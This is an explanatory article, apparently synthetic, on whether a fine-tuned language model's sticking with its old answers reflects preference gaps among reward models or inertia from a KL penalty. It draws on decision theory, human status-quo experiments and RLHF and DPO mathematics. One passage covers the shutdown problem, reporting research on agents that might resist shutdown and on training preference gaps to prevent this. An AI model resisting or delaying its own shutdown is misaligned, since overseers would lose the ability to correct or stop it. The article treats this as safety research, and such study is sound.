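# Reference-policy regularization and apparent preference gaps in fine-tuned models

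## What is a preference gap, and what else could make a fine-tuned model stay put?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, usually to make its answers more helpful or safer. In a common form, a second model, the reward model, scores each answer, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. A fine-tuned model may still answer as it did before, even when an alternative was available. One possible reason is disagreement between reward models. Some developers train against several, and if these rank two answers differently, neither answer wins with all of them. Decision theorists call this pattern a preference gap. The other possible reason is inertia. Many fine-tuning methods subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, and that penalty can keep the model giving its old answer however well the new one scores.

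Suppose a developer has a medical-information assistant. When users ask whether two common painkillers can be taken together, it refers them to a pharmacist nine times in ten and otherwise answers directly, giving the dose limits. The developer fine-tunes it against three reward models, each trained on ratings from a different group of people. Afterward, the assistant still refers most users to a pharmacist.

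Perhaps two of the reward models score the direct answer higher, by 0.4 and 0.3 points, while the third scores it 0.2 lower, and the training method moves the assistant only where all three agree. Or perhaps all three score the direct answer 0.1 higher, but the penalty for moving away from the starting model outweighed that gain. The transcripts could look much the same in both cases. A developer who wanted the direct answer would have to settle a disagreement between groups of raters in the first case, but only lower the penalty coefficient in the second.

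### Preference, indifference and the gap

Decision theory defines preference using a relation between options, "at least as good as". An agent prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as good as Y but does not rank Y at least as good as X. If it ranks each at least as good as the other, it is indifferent. If it ranks neither at least as good as the other, it has a preference gap. An agent's preferences are complete if they contain no gaps.

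An indifferent agent and an agent with a preference gap both lack a preference between two options, so an observer cannot tell them apart from a single choice. The usual test is to sweeten one option, by adding a small bonus that every evaluator counts as an improvement, and see whether the choice changes. An indifferent agent will now prefer the sweetened option, because the two were exactly level before, while an agent with a gap will still lack a preference after at least some sweetenings.

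Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, explains the difference with ice cream. A person may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function (a single number for each option, with the higher number preferred) can reproduce this pattern. Pistachio would need the same number as each of the mints, so the two mints would have equal numbers even though the person prefers one of them.

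Preference gaps can be wide or narrow. Thornley writes that he would prefer the pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint, so a large enough change to one option gives him a preference. He calls such preferences locally incomplete. He calls preferences globally incomplete when no improvement or worsening, however large, would create a preference.

A committee whose members hold vetoes has gaps of the local kind. In their 2023 essay *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine sharing a pizza and swapping it for another only if both of them prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they hold an anchovy pizza, David vetoes a swap for either mushroom or pepperoni, even though both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Each man's own preferences are complete, so the gap comes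 entirely from the unanimity rule.

Several reward models under a unanimity rule form the same kind of committee. On the first account of the painkiller assistant, the direct answer leads by 0.4 and 0.3 in two reward models and trails by 0.2 in the third. Adding a bonus of 0.1 to its score in every model makes these margins 0.5, 0.4 and −0.1, so there is still no unanimous winner. The direct answer needs a bonus of more than 0.2 to win in all three, and the pharmacist answer needs more than 0.4. The gap is therefore 0.6 points wide, and the disagreement between the reward models determines its width. If a single reward model scored the two answers exactly equal, there would be no gap, because any bonus would decide between them.

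### What training does, and what a KL penalty costs

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) describes a language model in reinforcement learning terms as a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. It is usually a neural network that developers have trained on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. A reward-model ensemble is several such networks used together, and differences between their scores suggest that the score is uncertain or that the raters disagree. Fine-tuning samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy to raise the average score.

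Left to itself this process tends to go wrong, because reward models make mistakes and training finds them. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists some of the symptoms, among them repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a badly wrong answer. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of a model, the reference policy, and penalise distance from it. The reference policy is usually the model from which this stage of training starts. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt x, with π the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy, it is

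KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) × ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y. In words: take the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become, and average these logarithms using the new policy's own probabilities. The KL penalty is this quantity times a coefficient, beta, and training maximises the average reward minus the penalty.

The painkiller assistant shows the size of the effect. If its two answers are the only possible responses, the reference policy gives probability 0.9 to the pharmacist answer and 0.1 to the direct one. The divergence for moving to an even split is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511. With beta at 0.5, the penalty is about 0.26. If all three reward models score the direct answer 0.1 higher, as on the second account, giving it forty percentage points more often raises the average score by 0.04, so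 the penalty is about six times the gain. A complete reversal, to 0.1 and 0.9, would raise the average score by 0.08 and carry a penalty of 0.88.

The penalty depends heavily on how unlikely the new response was at the start. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the penalty as applying when training raises the probability of responses that the reference policy made improbable. If the assistant had begun with one chance in a thousand of answering directly, the divergence at an even split would be 2.76, more than five times as large, though users would see the same mix of responses.

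Lambert's textbook describes the KL penalty as the most popular method of its kind, and reports that most implementations of this sort of training still used it in 2026. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects leave it out, and cites the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models. Anyone who suspects inertia in a particular model should first check whether its training run had a penalty, and with what coefficient. A zero coefficient removes the most obvious source of inertia, but a policy can also be inert because it is slow to learn.

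### Reading a missing preference off behaviour

The question of gaps in trained models arose from work on the shutdown problem, which is how to build capable agents that will let people switch them off. Thornley starts from theorems about agents with complete preferences. Such an agent can lack a preference between a short run and a long one, but a slight improvement to either run makes the agent prefer it. The agent may then resist shutdown if the long run improved, or seek shutdown if the short run did. A preference gap survives such small improvements, so Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for the problem's difficulty needs substantial further assumptions where catastrophe is at stake, and that the technical remedies reduce performance considerably. Anyone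 who relies on a gap for safety still needs a way to establish that a trained model has one.

Researchers define a lack of preference by what an agent does, because a neural network has no ranking of options that an observer could look up. They use two definitions. Under the older one, which goes back to the economist Truman Bewley's work on choice under uncertainty, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would choose the status quo, the option it keeps by doing nothing. The pizza committee fits this definition because it keeps whichever pizza is already on the table, anchovy or mushroom. Under the second definition, an agent lacks a preference if it would choose stochastically, sometimes taking one option and sometimes the other, and it has a preference only if it would choose the same one every time.

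In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, adopt the second definition and give three reasons. One is that some choices have no clear status quo. For example, an agent facing two doors for the first time is not already behind either.

Another argument draws on how people describe one another. If somebody picks A over B seven times in ten, we naturally suppose they have no preference, because otherwise they would be deliberately taking the worse option three times in ten, which seems irrational. This is reasonable up to a point, but people also choose inconsistently when they are tired or careless, and an exactly indifferent person might flip a coin. Stochastic choice alone does not distinguish indifference from a preference gap, so the sweetening test is still necessary.

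Their main reason is that the definition allows a proof. They assume that a competent agent with no preference between two options will not give anything up to change the odds between them, just as someone happy to let a coin decide between two restaurants has no reason to buy a weighted coin. Let X⁻ and Y⁻ be slightly worse versions of X and Y. If the agent lacks a preference between X and Y, then it prefers any gamble between X and Y to any gamble between X⁻ and Y⁻, whatever the odds in each, provided that both outcomes are possible in both gambles. If X is a short run and Y a long one, the agent will not give anything up to delay its own shutdown. The status-quo definition does not lead to this result so directly, which is a good reason to choose the other definition for research on shutdown.

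The stochastic definition is less useful for explaining why a fine-tuned model stayed put, because under a KL penalty nearly everything counts as a lack of preference. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every option some probability, so does the best policy under the penalty. Language models compute their probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely responses, the painkiller assistant has a tiny chance of replying with a soup recipe. Taken literally, the definition then implies that the assistant has no preference between the soup recipe and either sensible answer.

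Cullen and colleagues apply the definition loosely. They count an agent as having a preference if it picks one option with probability extremely close to 1, and they measure other cases by degree, using the Shannon entropy of the choice. For two options, this runs from 0, when the agent always picks the same one, to 1, when it splits evenly. This fixes the absurd cases, but the measure can still reflect where the model started. The painkiller assistant had an entropy of 0.47 before any fine-tuning, and a heavy penalty would keep it near 0.47 whether or not the reward models agreed. If the reference policy split evenly, a heavy penalty would likewise keep the fine-tuned model's entropy close to 1. Cullen and colleagues list a KL penalty toward a stochastic reference policy among the other possible ways to train agents to choose stochastically. In the April 2026 version of their paper, they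 set the penalty coefficient to zero for their language-model runs, so a penalty cannot explain the stochastic choice in those runs.

The status-quo definition looks better suited to fine-tuning. The objection that some choices have no status quo mostly doesn't apply here, since the status quo is whatever the starting model would have done. But the starting model is usually also the reference policy, toward which the KL penalty pulls the fine-tuned model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of reward divided by beta, then rescales so that the total is 1. With beta at 0.5 and a reward lead of 0.1, the direct answer rises from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent. The pharmacist answer remains more likely until the direct answer's lead reaches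 about 1.1 points. Sweetening the direct answer by 0.2 raises its probability to 17 per cent, but an observer who records only the model's most likely answer will find the same referral to the pharmacist before and after. To that observer, the assistant kept the status quo and did not respond to a sweetening, as an agent with a preference gap would, even though all three reward models scored the direct answer higher from the start.

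## Does sticking with the status quo show that preferences are incomplete?

Economists observed the painkiller assistant's puzzle in people long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. Many people keep the pension plan, electricity supplier or car insurance they already have, even when they could switch. Staying put doesn't by itself show a preference gap, although a gap would explain it. People with no gaps might stay put because switching is a nuisance or because they expect to regret it. Staying put also isn't the only way to handle a gap, since someone who has one might choose by tossing a coin.

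### Bewley's two assumptions

Most later work on gaps and the status quo starts from Bewley (2002), *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities of the outcomes, from uncertainty, where they do not. Standard decision theory removes this distinction by giving each person a single subjective probability for every event. Bewley objected that, under this theory, two people with the same goals and information who disagree about a decision must hold different probabilities, so they should be willing to bet against each other. Yet people often disagree and seldom bet outside casinos and racetracks.

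He therefore dropped the assumption that preferences are complete and kept essentially all the others. He proved that a person who satisfies the remaining assumptions acts on a set of probability distributions, called priors, instead of a single one. Write Π for the set, E_π[x] for the expected value of gamble x under the prior π, and x ≻ y for "she prefers x to y". Then

x ≻ y if and only if E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π.

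This is the same unanimity rule that the pizza committee uses, except that priors replace people. When developers train a model against several reward models, each reward model's score corresponds to the expected value under one prior.

Suppose a bag holds 100 balls, some red and some black, in unknown proportions. Anna owns a ticket that pays $10 if someone draws a red ball. She cares only about expected money and has two priors, one putting the chance of red at 40 per cent and the other at 60. (Bewley's set would also contain every probability in between, but the two extremes settle all the comparisons here.) The ticket is worth $4 under the first prior and $6 under the second. If a friend offers her $5 for it, the cash is better by $1 under the first prior and worse by $1 under the second, so she has no preference. If the friend raises the offer to $5.50, the cash is better by $1.50 under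 the first prior and worse by 50 cents under the second, so she still has no preference. She prefers the cash only when it exceeds $6 and the ticket only when the cash is below $4, which leaves a gap of $2.

The example so far doesn't determine what Anna will do when her friend offers $5.50. To predict her choice, Bewley adds an assumption he calls inertia, which is that a person leaves the status quo only for something she prefers to it. Anna then keeps the ticket. If she had started with $5.50 in cash, she would have kept the cash. Bewley says rationality does not require inertia, which he calls "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality." Without it, choices between unranked options would be arbitrary. Anna might take the $5.50 because she needed change for the bus, and her preferences would be just as incomplete.

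Bewley also had to define the status quo, which is hard because if a person chooses a plan for her whole life at the outset, nothing in the plan is obviously the thing she already has. He offers three versions of inertia. In the first, an alternative appears that she had given zero probability, and the status quo is whatever she had planned before then. In the second, she anticipates the new alternatives, and her plan uses them only if every plan that left them out would be worse under all her priors. In the third, she keeps making rough plans, since nobody plans for every contingency, and abandons one only when she judges that an improvement requires it. Bewley thinks the third version is probably the one to use in applications.

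Bewley writes that the testable predictions of his theory come largely from inertia. If we assume only unanimity, a person may choose any option that no other option beats under every prior, and she may choose differently tomorrow. She may even express a strong liking for one of two options that the theory leaves unranked. An experiment in which people keep what they have therefore tests unanimity and inertia together, and mostly tests inertia.

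Apart from prediction, inertia serves two purposes in the theory. It stops a person with gaps in their preferences from trading round a cycle at a loss, and it explains why some bets are not made. Anna will not bet on red against someone who puts its chance between 50 and 70 per cent, because their ranges overlap. Two such people bet only if the lowest probability one gives the event exceeds the highest the other gives it.

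A person can also show inertia without a preference gap. Ben, for example, has a single prior of 50 per cent and values the ticket at $5, but counts the trouble of each swap as a $1 loss. He therefore sells the ticket only for more than $6 and buys it only for less than $4, which are the same thresholds as Anna's. No series of offers to swap the ticket and cash, whatever the sums, could tell the two of them apart.

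Other offers distinguish Anna from Ben. Suppose the friend opens the bag and shows that it holds 50 red balls and 50 black. Bewley's theorem requires every prior to agree with a known probability, so Anna's two priors become one and she accepts $5.01. Ben still wants more than $6. If the bag stays closed but the friend offers to exchange the ticket for one that pays $10.50 on the same draw, Anna accepts because the new ticket is better under every prior. Ben keeps his old ticket because the new one's expected value to him is only 25 cents higher.

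### Ranking options by their worst value

Maxmin choice uses the same set of priors as Bewley's rule but leaves no preference gaps, because it gives every option a single number. Under this rule, a person values each option at its lowest expected value under any of her priors and takes the option with the highest such value. If Anna followed this rule, she would value the ticket at $4, so she would sell it for $4.50 and would not buy it at that price. She would end up with the $4.50 whether she started with the ticket or the money.

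Unanimity compares the options one prior at a time. Swapping the ticket for $4.50 gains Anna 50 cents under her first prior but loses her $1.50 under her second, so under unanimity with inertia she keeps the ticket. This protects her from doing worse than the ticket under any prior she takes seriously. Maxmin also looks cautious, but under it she takes the $4.50 because that option has the better worst case.

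*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) uses the two rules to describe one decision maker. Her choice is objectively rational if she could convince any reasonable person that it was right, and subjectively rational if nobody could convince her that it was wrong. The paper gives axioms under which a single set of priors represents both relations. Unanimity gives the objective relation, which usually has gaps, and maxmin gives the subjective one, which has none. The paper compares this with law. A criminal court acquits unless guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt, so a default fills the gaps in what anyone can prove. A civil court has no such default and must find for one side or the other on weaker grounds.

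Consistent choice doesn't show that preferences are complete, either. A person who always sells the ticket for $4.50 behaves as if her preferences were complete, but she may be unable to justify the sale to anyone whose prior is 60 per cent, and may know it. Her consistency shows only that she has some rule for deciding, possibly one for cases that her considered preferences don't settle.

### From status quo bias back to preferences

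Bewley assumes gaps and inertia and derives the behaviour, while Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, starts from the behaviour. He gives a person a separate ranking of gambles for each possible status quo, and one more for when there is none. He then assumes status quo bias, meaning that if she prefers option A to option B when she does not hold A, she strictly prefers A when she does. With further axioms, he proves that she acts as if she had a set of priors and left the status quo only for something better under all of them. In a tighter version of the theorem, she uses a single prior from inside the set when she has no status quo. She might then choose cash over the ticket only if the cash exceeded $5, yet refuse to sell the same ticket for less than $6 once it was hers.

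Ortoleva presents the theorem as a behavioural justification for Bewley's incomplete preferences, but it is weaker evidence that someone who sticks with the status quo actually has incomplete preferences. All the rankings he starts from are complete, and the incomplete relation appears only when we ask which options she would leave the status quo for. In the tighter version, she is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility whenever she starts with nothing. It would be odd to say that she cannot compare the ticket with the cash, since she does compare them until she owns one.

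The other axioms also matter, because they exclude people like Ben. One requires a person to accept a swap that gives her something at least as good in every possible state of the world. Ben violates it whenever he refuses $5.50 for a $5 note. Another requires her to make the same decision to keep or swap after both options are mixed with the same third gamble. If the mixing halves the difference between the options, Ben gains half as much from swapping but still has $1 of trouble, so he can accept the full-size swap and refuse the half-size one. We cannot know whether a person satisfies these axioms just from seeing that she keeps her pension plan, and the theorem does not apply to her if she violates them.

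The economists Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok had worked on the same problem without probabilities. In their 2005 model, as Ortoleva describes it, a person leaves the status quo only for an option that does better on every one of several utility functions. A car owner who cares about price and safety would trade in her car only for one that was both cheaper and safer. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (Maltz and Romagnoli, 2015) describes their later model, in which the person has a single utility function and therefore no gaps in her preferences, and the status quo only narrows the set of options from which she picks the best. She may keep her old car under either model, under the first because she cannot weigh price against safety, and under the second because she doesn't consider some better cars, even though she can weigh the two.

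Gerasimou (2015), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias*, shows that a theory of preference gaps does not need preferences that shift with the status quo. His decision maker has the same incomplete preferences whatever she holds. Suppose she has insurance policy A and considers policies B and C. She switches only to a policy that she prefers to A and to which she prefers no other available policy. If she instead has no insurance and considers all three, she buys one only if she prefers it to at least one of the others and prefers none of them to it. So if she cannot rank any two of the policies, she keeps A in the first case and puts off buying in the second.

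This account predicts deferral as well as sticking with the status quo, whereas in Ortoleva's tighter version a person without a status quo chooses rather than defers. Gerasimou cites studies in which between 20 and 45 per cent of people deferred, though most of the studies used hypothetical questionnaires. His model also limits how strong the bias can be. If a person picks only B when she can choose freely between A and B, she still picks B when she already holds A. A bias strong enough to overturn a clear preference would therefore count against his model. When her preferences are complete, the model reduces to ordinary rational choice and predicts neither deferral nor status quo bias.

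### Explanations that need no gap

Loss aversion is the most familiar alternative explanation. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have, and that losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. Maltz and Romagnoli work through a case with known odds, in which a loss counts 3.4 times as much as an equal gain. One gamble pays $10 or $4 with equal probability, and the other pays $7 or $6. With $7 as the reference point, the safer gamble scores 4.8 and the other 3.4, so a person chooses the safer one. If she first receives the $10-or-$4 gamble and judges both gambles against it, it still scores 3.4 but the safer one falls to 1.8, so she keeps the gamble she has. Her ranking is complete at each reference point, and her choice changes only because the reference point has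 moved.

Regret works in a similar way. Sautua's dissertation, *Essays on Decision Making under Uncertainty*, describes regret as what a person may feel when her choice turns out worse than another would have. If she gives up a lottery ticket and it wins, she will know that she once held the winning ticket. A person who expects to mind this more than she would enjoy the opposite result will keep her ticket even if the odds are the same. In two experiments reported on the Freakonomics blog, many participants refused to exchange a lottery ticket for another plus a bonus. More people exchanged when the researchers handed out the tickets in sealed envelopes, so that nobody could later find out what she had given up. Hiding the ticket numbers did not change the odds or people's ability to judge them.

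### Experiments on people

*Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?* (Sautua, 2017) compares regret and indecision as causes of inertia in a laboratory experiment. Each participant received one of two gambles at random and could keep it or switch to the other and receive a small bonus. In one condition both gambles had the same known odds, and in another participants did not know the odds of either. Bewley's theory predicts that everyone in the first condition will switch, because with known odds the bonus makes the other gamble better under any prior. But 31 per cent kept their gamble when the odds were known, compared with 49 per cent when they were unknown. Sautua concludes from the experiment as a whole that aversion to regret and indecision about unknown odds are equally important causes of inertia. The 31 per cent is a problem for inferring a preference gap from sticking,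 because these participants gave up the bonus even though they had all the information they needed to compare the gambles.

A follow-up found the same pattern, with higher refusal rates. Sautua (2016), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification*, recruited 100 people at the University of California, Los Angeles. In one group, 51 people chose five of the ten numbers on a ten-sided die, then chose one of two dice, and would win $10 if it showed one of their numbers. The other 49 chose a colour and one of two bags, each with ten red and blue balls in unknown proportions, and would win $10 if a ball of their colour was drawn. Sautua then offered everyone an extra ten cents to switch to the other die or bag. In the dice group 47 per cent refused, compared with 61 per cent in the bag group. The difference of 14 percentage points is close to the 18 in the earlier experiment, but with so few people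 it is only weak evidence by itself (p = 0.078 on a one-tailed test).

Refusals to switch were more common than in the earlier experiment, by 16 points for known odds and 12 for unknown ones. Sautua attributes this to his only deliberate change, which was to let people pick the die or bag themselves. Picking a die gives people no information about it, so a change in their priors cannot explain the increase. He suggests that they expected to blame themselves more if a switch went badly, which is an explanation based on regret.

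Participants could also have worked out the supposedly unknown odds in the follow-up. An assistant decided how many red balls went into each bag by drawing a number from 0 to 10 out of a cup in front of them. Every mix was therefore equally likely, and averaging over them gives a 50 per cent chance of winning. Sautua relies on this when he argues that a maxmin chooser has only one prior here and should switch for the bonus. But Bewley's priors must agree with known probabilities too, so a participant who did the averaging would have had no preference gap either. The 14 extra points are evidence of indecision only to the extent that participants treated the mix as unknown despite watching the draw.

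Sautua next offered everyone a split gamble, which used both dice or both bags for half the prize each and paid no bonus. Bewley's theory with inertia predicts that those who had kept their original gamble would keep it again. But 20 of the 30 people who had kept their bag took the split, as did 13 of the 24 who had kept their die. They left the status quo as soon as they could do so without giving up their own gamble altogether, which fits a fear of picking the wrong bag better than it fits a rule of staying put unless another option is better under every prior.

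Maltz and Romagnoli varied which options had unknown odds. Their participants, 143 New York University undergraduates, first chose between gambles side by side. In 15 of these choices, one gamble paid $10 or $4 depending on the colour of a poker chip drawn from a bag. Later they were given that gamble and decided whether to keep it or switch to each of the same 15 alternatives. The study measured status quo bias as the increase in how often participants chose the gamble once they owned it. A bag with known odds held 50 chips of each colour. A bag with unknown odds was to be filled at the end according to the last two digits of a stock market index, which nobody could know beforehand.

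| Gamble she owns | Alternative | Rise in her chance of choosing the owned gamble | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known odds | Known odds | 4 points (not significant) | 33 |
| Known odds | Unknown odds | 12 points | 43 |
| Unknown odds | Known odds | 10 points | 31 |
| Unknown odds | Unknown odds | 1 point (not significant) | 36 |

In the two groups with a bias, people wanted about 5 or 6 per cent more in expected payoff to give up what they owned. Loss aversion predicts a bias in all four groups, so it is right about two, while Bewley's theory is right about three. Bewley's theory correctly predicts no bias where both odds are known and can explain a bias where one is unknown, but it fails in the last row.

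Anna's example shows why it fails there if we replace her $5 in cash with a ticket on a second closed bag. If the chance of red in each bag may lie anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, independently of the other, her ticket may be worth up to $2 more or less than the new one, whereas it differed from the cash by at most $1. Two unknown bags should therefore be harder to compare than one bag and cash, and the bias should grow. Maltz and Romagnoli prove a similar result. If a person's priors are spread evenly around an equal mix and she shows the bias when one gamble has unknown odds, she should also show it when both do.

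The proof depends on that even spread. If Anna believed that the two bags had the same mix, the two tickets would be worth the same under each of her priors, and ten cents would be enough to make her switch. Participants who thought about both bags in the same way would behave like the people in the last row of the table, whether or not their preferences had gaps. Maltz and Romagnoli conjecture that the gap arises because people find it hard to compare options of different kinds, rather than because the odds are unknown, but they leave testing this to later work. Their conjecture would not explain why Sautua's participants, who faced two bags of the same kind, were still more reluctant to switch than the people with dice. However, the two experiments differ in several ways. Sautua compared different people, and his bags differed only by a ten-cent bonus, while Maltz and Romagnoli compared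 each person's choices with her own earlier ones over a wide range of prizes.

In all these experiments, an observer uses the status quo to look for gaps. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) describes an experiment without one. Each participant made 21 choices between two urns of 100 balls, with €15 for drawing her chosen colour. The first urn went from all red to all black in steps of five balls, and participants knew its contents each time. The second urn never changed, and only a colleague who had no other part in the experiment knew what was in it. For each choice, the participant could name an urn or answer "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for her.

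A person with a single prior for the second urn should use the third response at most once, in the row where the two chances of winning are equal. The same holds for someone who ranks by the worst value, since she too gives the second urn one number. But a person with Anna's priors has no preference when the first urn offers a 45, 50 or 55 per cent chance, so she may leave all three choices to the random device. About half of the participants used the third response more than once. Hardly anyone did when Cettolin and Riedl replaced the second urn with a sure payment, so carelessness and a general fondness for letting chance decide are unlikely explanations. They also measured people's insensitivity to small changes in probability, and it could not account for the pattern. When they raised the prize on the second urn, many people again chose the random device.

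This is the best evidence here that people have preference gaps, and it doesn't involve a status quo. It probably understates how common gaps are, because someone with a gap may still name an urn. Sautua's participants with dice stuck with a gamble even though the odds were known, and a theory that traces gaps to unknown odds allows no gap there. People seem to have both gaps and inertia, and each occurs without the other.

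An earlier experiment by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer, which Cettolin and Riedl discuss, used postponement instead. Participants put off choosing between a gamble and a sure sum until a later session, even when waiting cost them a little. Danan and Ziegelmeyer took this as true indecision. Cettolin and Riedl object that this conclusion needs a further assumption linking preference gaps to a liking for flexibility, since a person may know what she prefers today and still pay to be able to choose later.

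### Designing a test

To find out why someone keeps an option, an experimenter should first change which option that person starts with, while keeping the options themselves the same. If Anna ends up with the ticket whether she starts with it or with cash, she probably prefers it. If she keeps whichever she starts with, the status quo matters, but preference gaps, switching costs, loss aversion and regret would all produce that result. A round with no starting option, like the side-by-side choices of Maltz and Romagnoli, helps measure the size of the effect.

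The next step is to hold the status quo fixed and change how much people know. Telling Anna what is in the bag removes the disagreement between her priors, so any reluctance that remains must have another source. Testing with only one uncertain option is not enough, because the uncertainty also makes the two options less alike. Maltz and Romagnoli could separate the effects of uncertainty and dissimilarity only because they included a group in which the odds of both options were unknown.

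Experiments also need to give people a way to avoid choosing. Otherwise, a person with a preference gap must pick something, and an observer will read her pick as a preference. Letting her postpone the choice or leave it to a random device can reveal the gap, as long as the experimenter varies the offers enough to distinguish it from indifference.

Offering someone a slightly better copy of what they already hold distinguishes a simple switching cost from other explanations. The table below compares this change with two of the others. In each row, Anna starts with the $10 ticket on the closed bag and turns down $5.10 for it.

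| Why she turns down $5.10 | If she starts with $5.10 instead | If she learns that the bag is half red | If the offer is a $10.50 ticket on the same draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| She puts the chance of red at 55 per cent | Buys the ticket | Sells for $5.10 | Switches |
| Her priors disagree, and she stays when in doubt | Keeps the cash | Sells for $5.10 | Switches |
| Every switch costs her $1 | Keeps the cash | Keeps the ticket | Keeps the old ticket |
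| Losses weigh more with her than gains | Keeps the cash | Keeps the ticket | Switches |
| She fears regretting a switch | Keeps the cash | Keeps the ticket | Switches |

Only the last two rows match. The sealed envelopes distinguish them, because if Anna can never learn how the ticket she gave up would have done, she has less to regret, but giving up the ticket is still a loss.

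## How does a KL penalty hold a policy near its starting point?

In the lottery example, Ben could compare his ticket with cash, but he kept the ticket because every swap cost him $1. A KL penalty has much the same effect on a language model, except that the size of the penalty depends on beta and on how heavily the reference policy favoured its usual answer.

### The best policy under the penalty

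For a single prompt, training maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty, or in symbols

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where r(y) is the reward for response y. The objective is older than modern language models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

The policy that maximises J, which the painkiller example has already used, is

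π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z. When we substitute this into J, the reference policy cancels out and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*),

an identity that appears in *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025). The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same, so J is highest when π is π*.

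For two answers A and B, dividing one probability by the other removes Z. Taking logarithms then gives

ln( π*(A)/π*(B) ) = ln( π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) )/β.

These logarithms are the log-odds of A against B. They are zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. Training therefore adds A's lead in reward, divided by beta, to the log-odds that A had under the reference policy. A becomes the more likely answer only if

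r(A) − r(B) > β ln( π_ref(B)/π_ref(A) ).

The right-hand side is the margin by which A must win to reverse the reference policy's ranking.

Suppose people also ask the medical-information assistant whether they can drink alcohol while taking an antibiotic. The reference policy refers them to a pharmacist 95 per cent of the time and answers directly 5 per cent of the time. The odds of a referral are therefore 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. For the tuned policy to give both answers equally often, the direct answer's reward must be 0.29 points higher than the referral's when beta is 0.1, and 2.94 points higher when beta is 1.

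| Lead of the direct answer | Its probability at beta 0.1 | Its probability at beta 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 12.5% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 51% |

Only the ratio of the lead in reward to beta matters, so we can't tell whether a beta of 0.1 is weak or strong without knowing the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten without changing beta makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to the rewards.

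When the two answers score the same, the policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* makes this point about equally correct answers. An observer who saw 95 referrals in 100 responses might infer a strong preference for referring people, even though the reward model scores both answers the same.

With beta at 1 and the direct answer leading by 1 point, the assistant still refers seven people in eight to the pharmacist, even though there is only one reward model and its preferences are complete. If the reference policy had favoured the direct answer by 19 to 1, the referral would have needed a lead of 2.94 points to overtake it. Over a wide range of rewards, the assistant keeps whichever answer it started with, as Ben keeps either the ticket or the cash.

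### Direct preference optimisation and rankings that do not flip

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same formula to do without a separate reward model. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, of which people preferred one (w) and rejected the other (l). Since the formula links rewards to probabilities, DPO can calculate the lead in reward that a policy implies:

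m = β [ ln( π(w)/π(l) ) − ln( π_ref(w)/π_ref(l) ) ].

Training adjusts the policy to reduce the loss for the pair, −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m). At the start, the policy is the same as the reference policy, so m is 0 and the loss is about 0.69.

Training can reduce this loss a good deal but still leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove that the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if the loss is at most −ln σ(βc), where c is the reference policy's log-odds in favour of the rejected response (Theorem 4.1). The ranking is correct when ln(π(w)/π(l)) is at least zero, and by the definition of m this happens when m is at least the reversal margin, βc.

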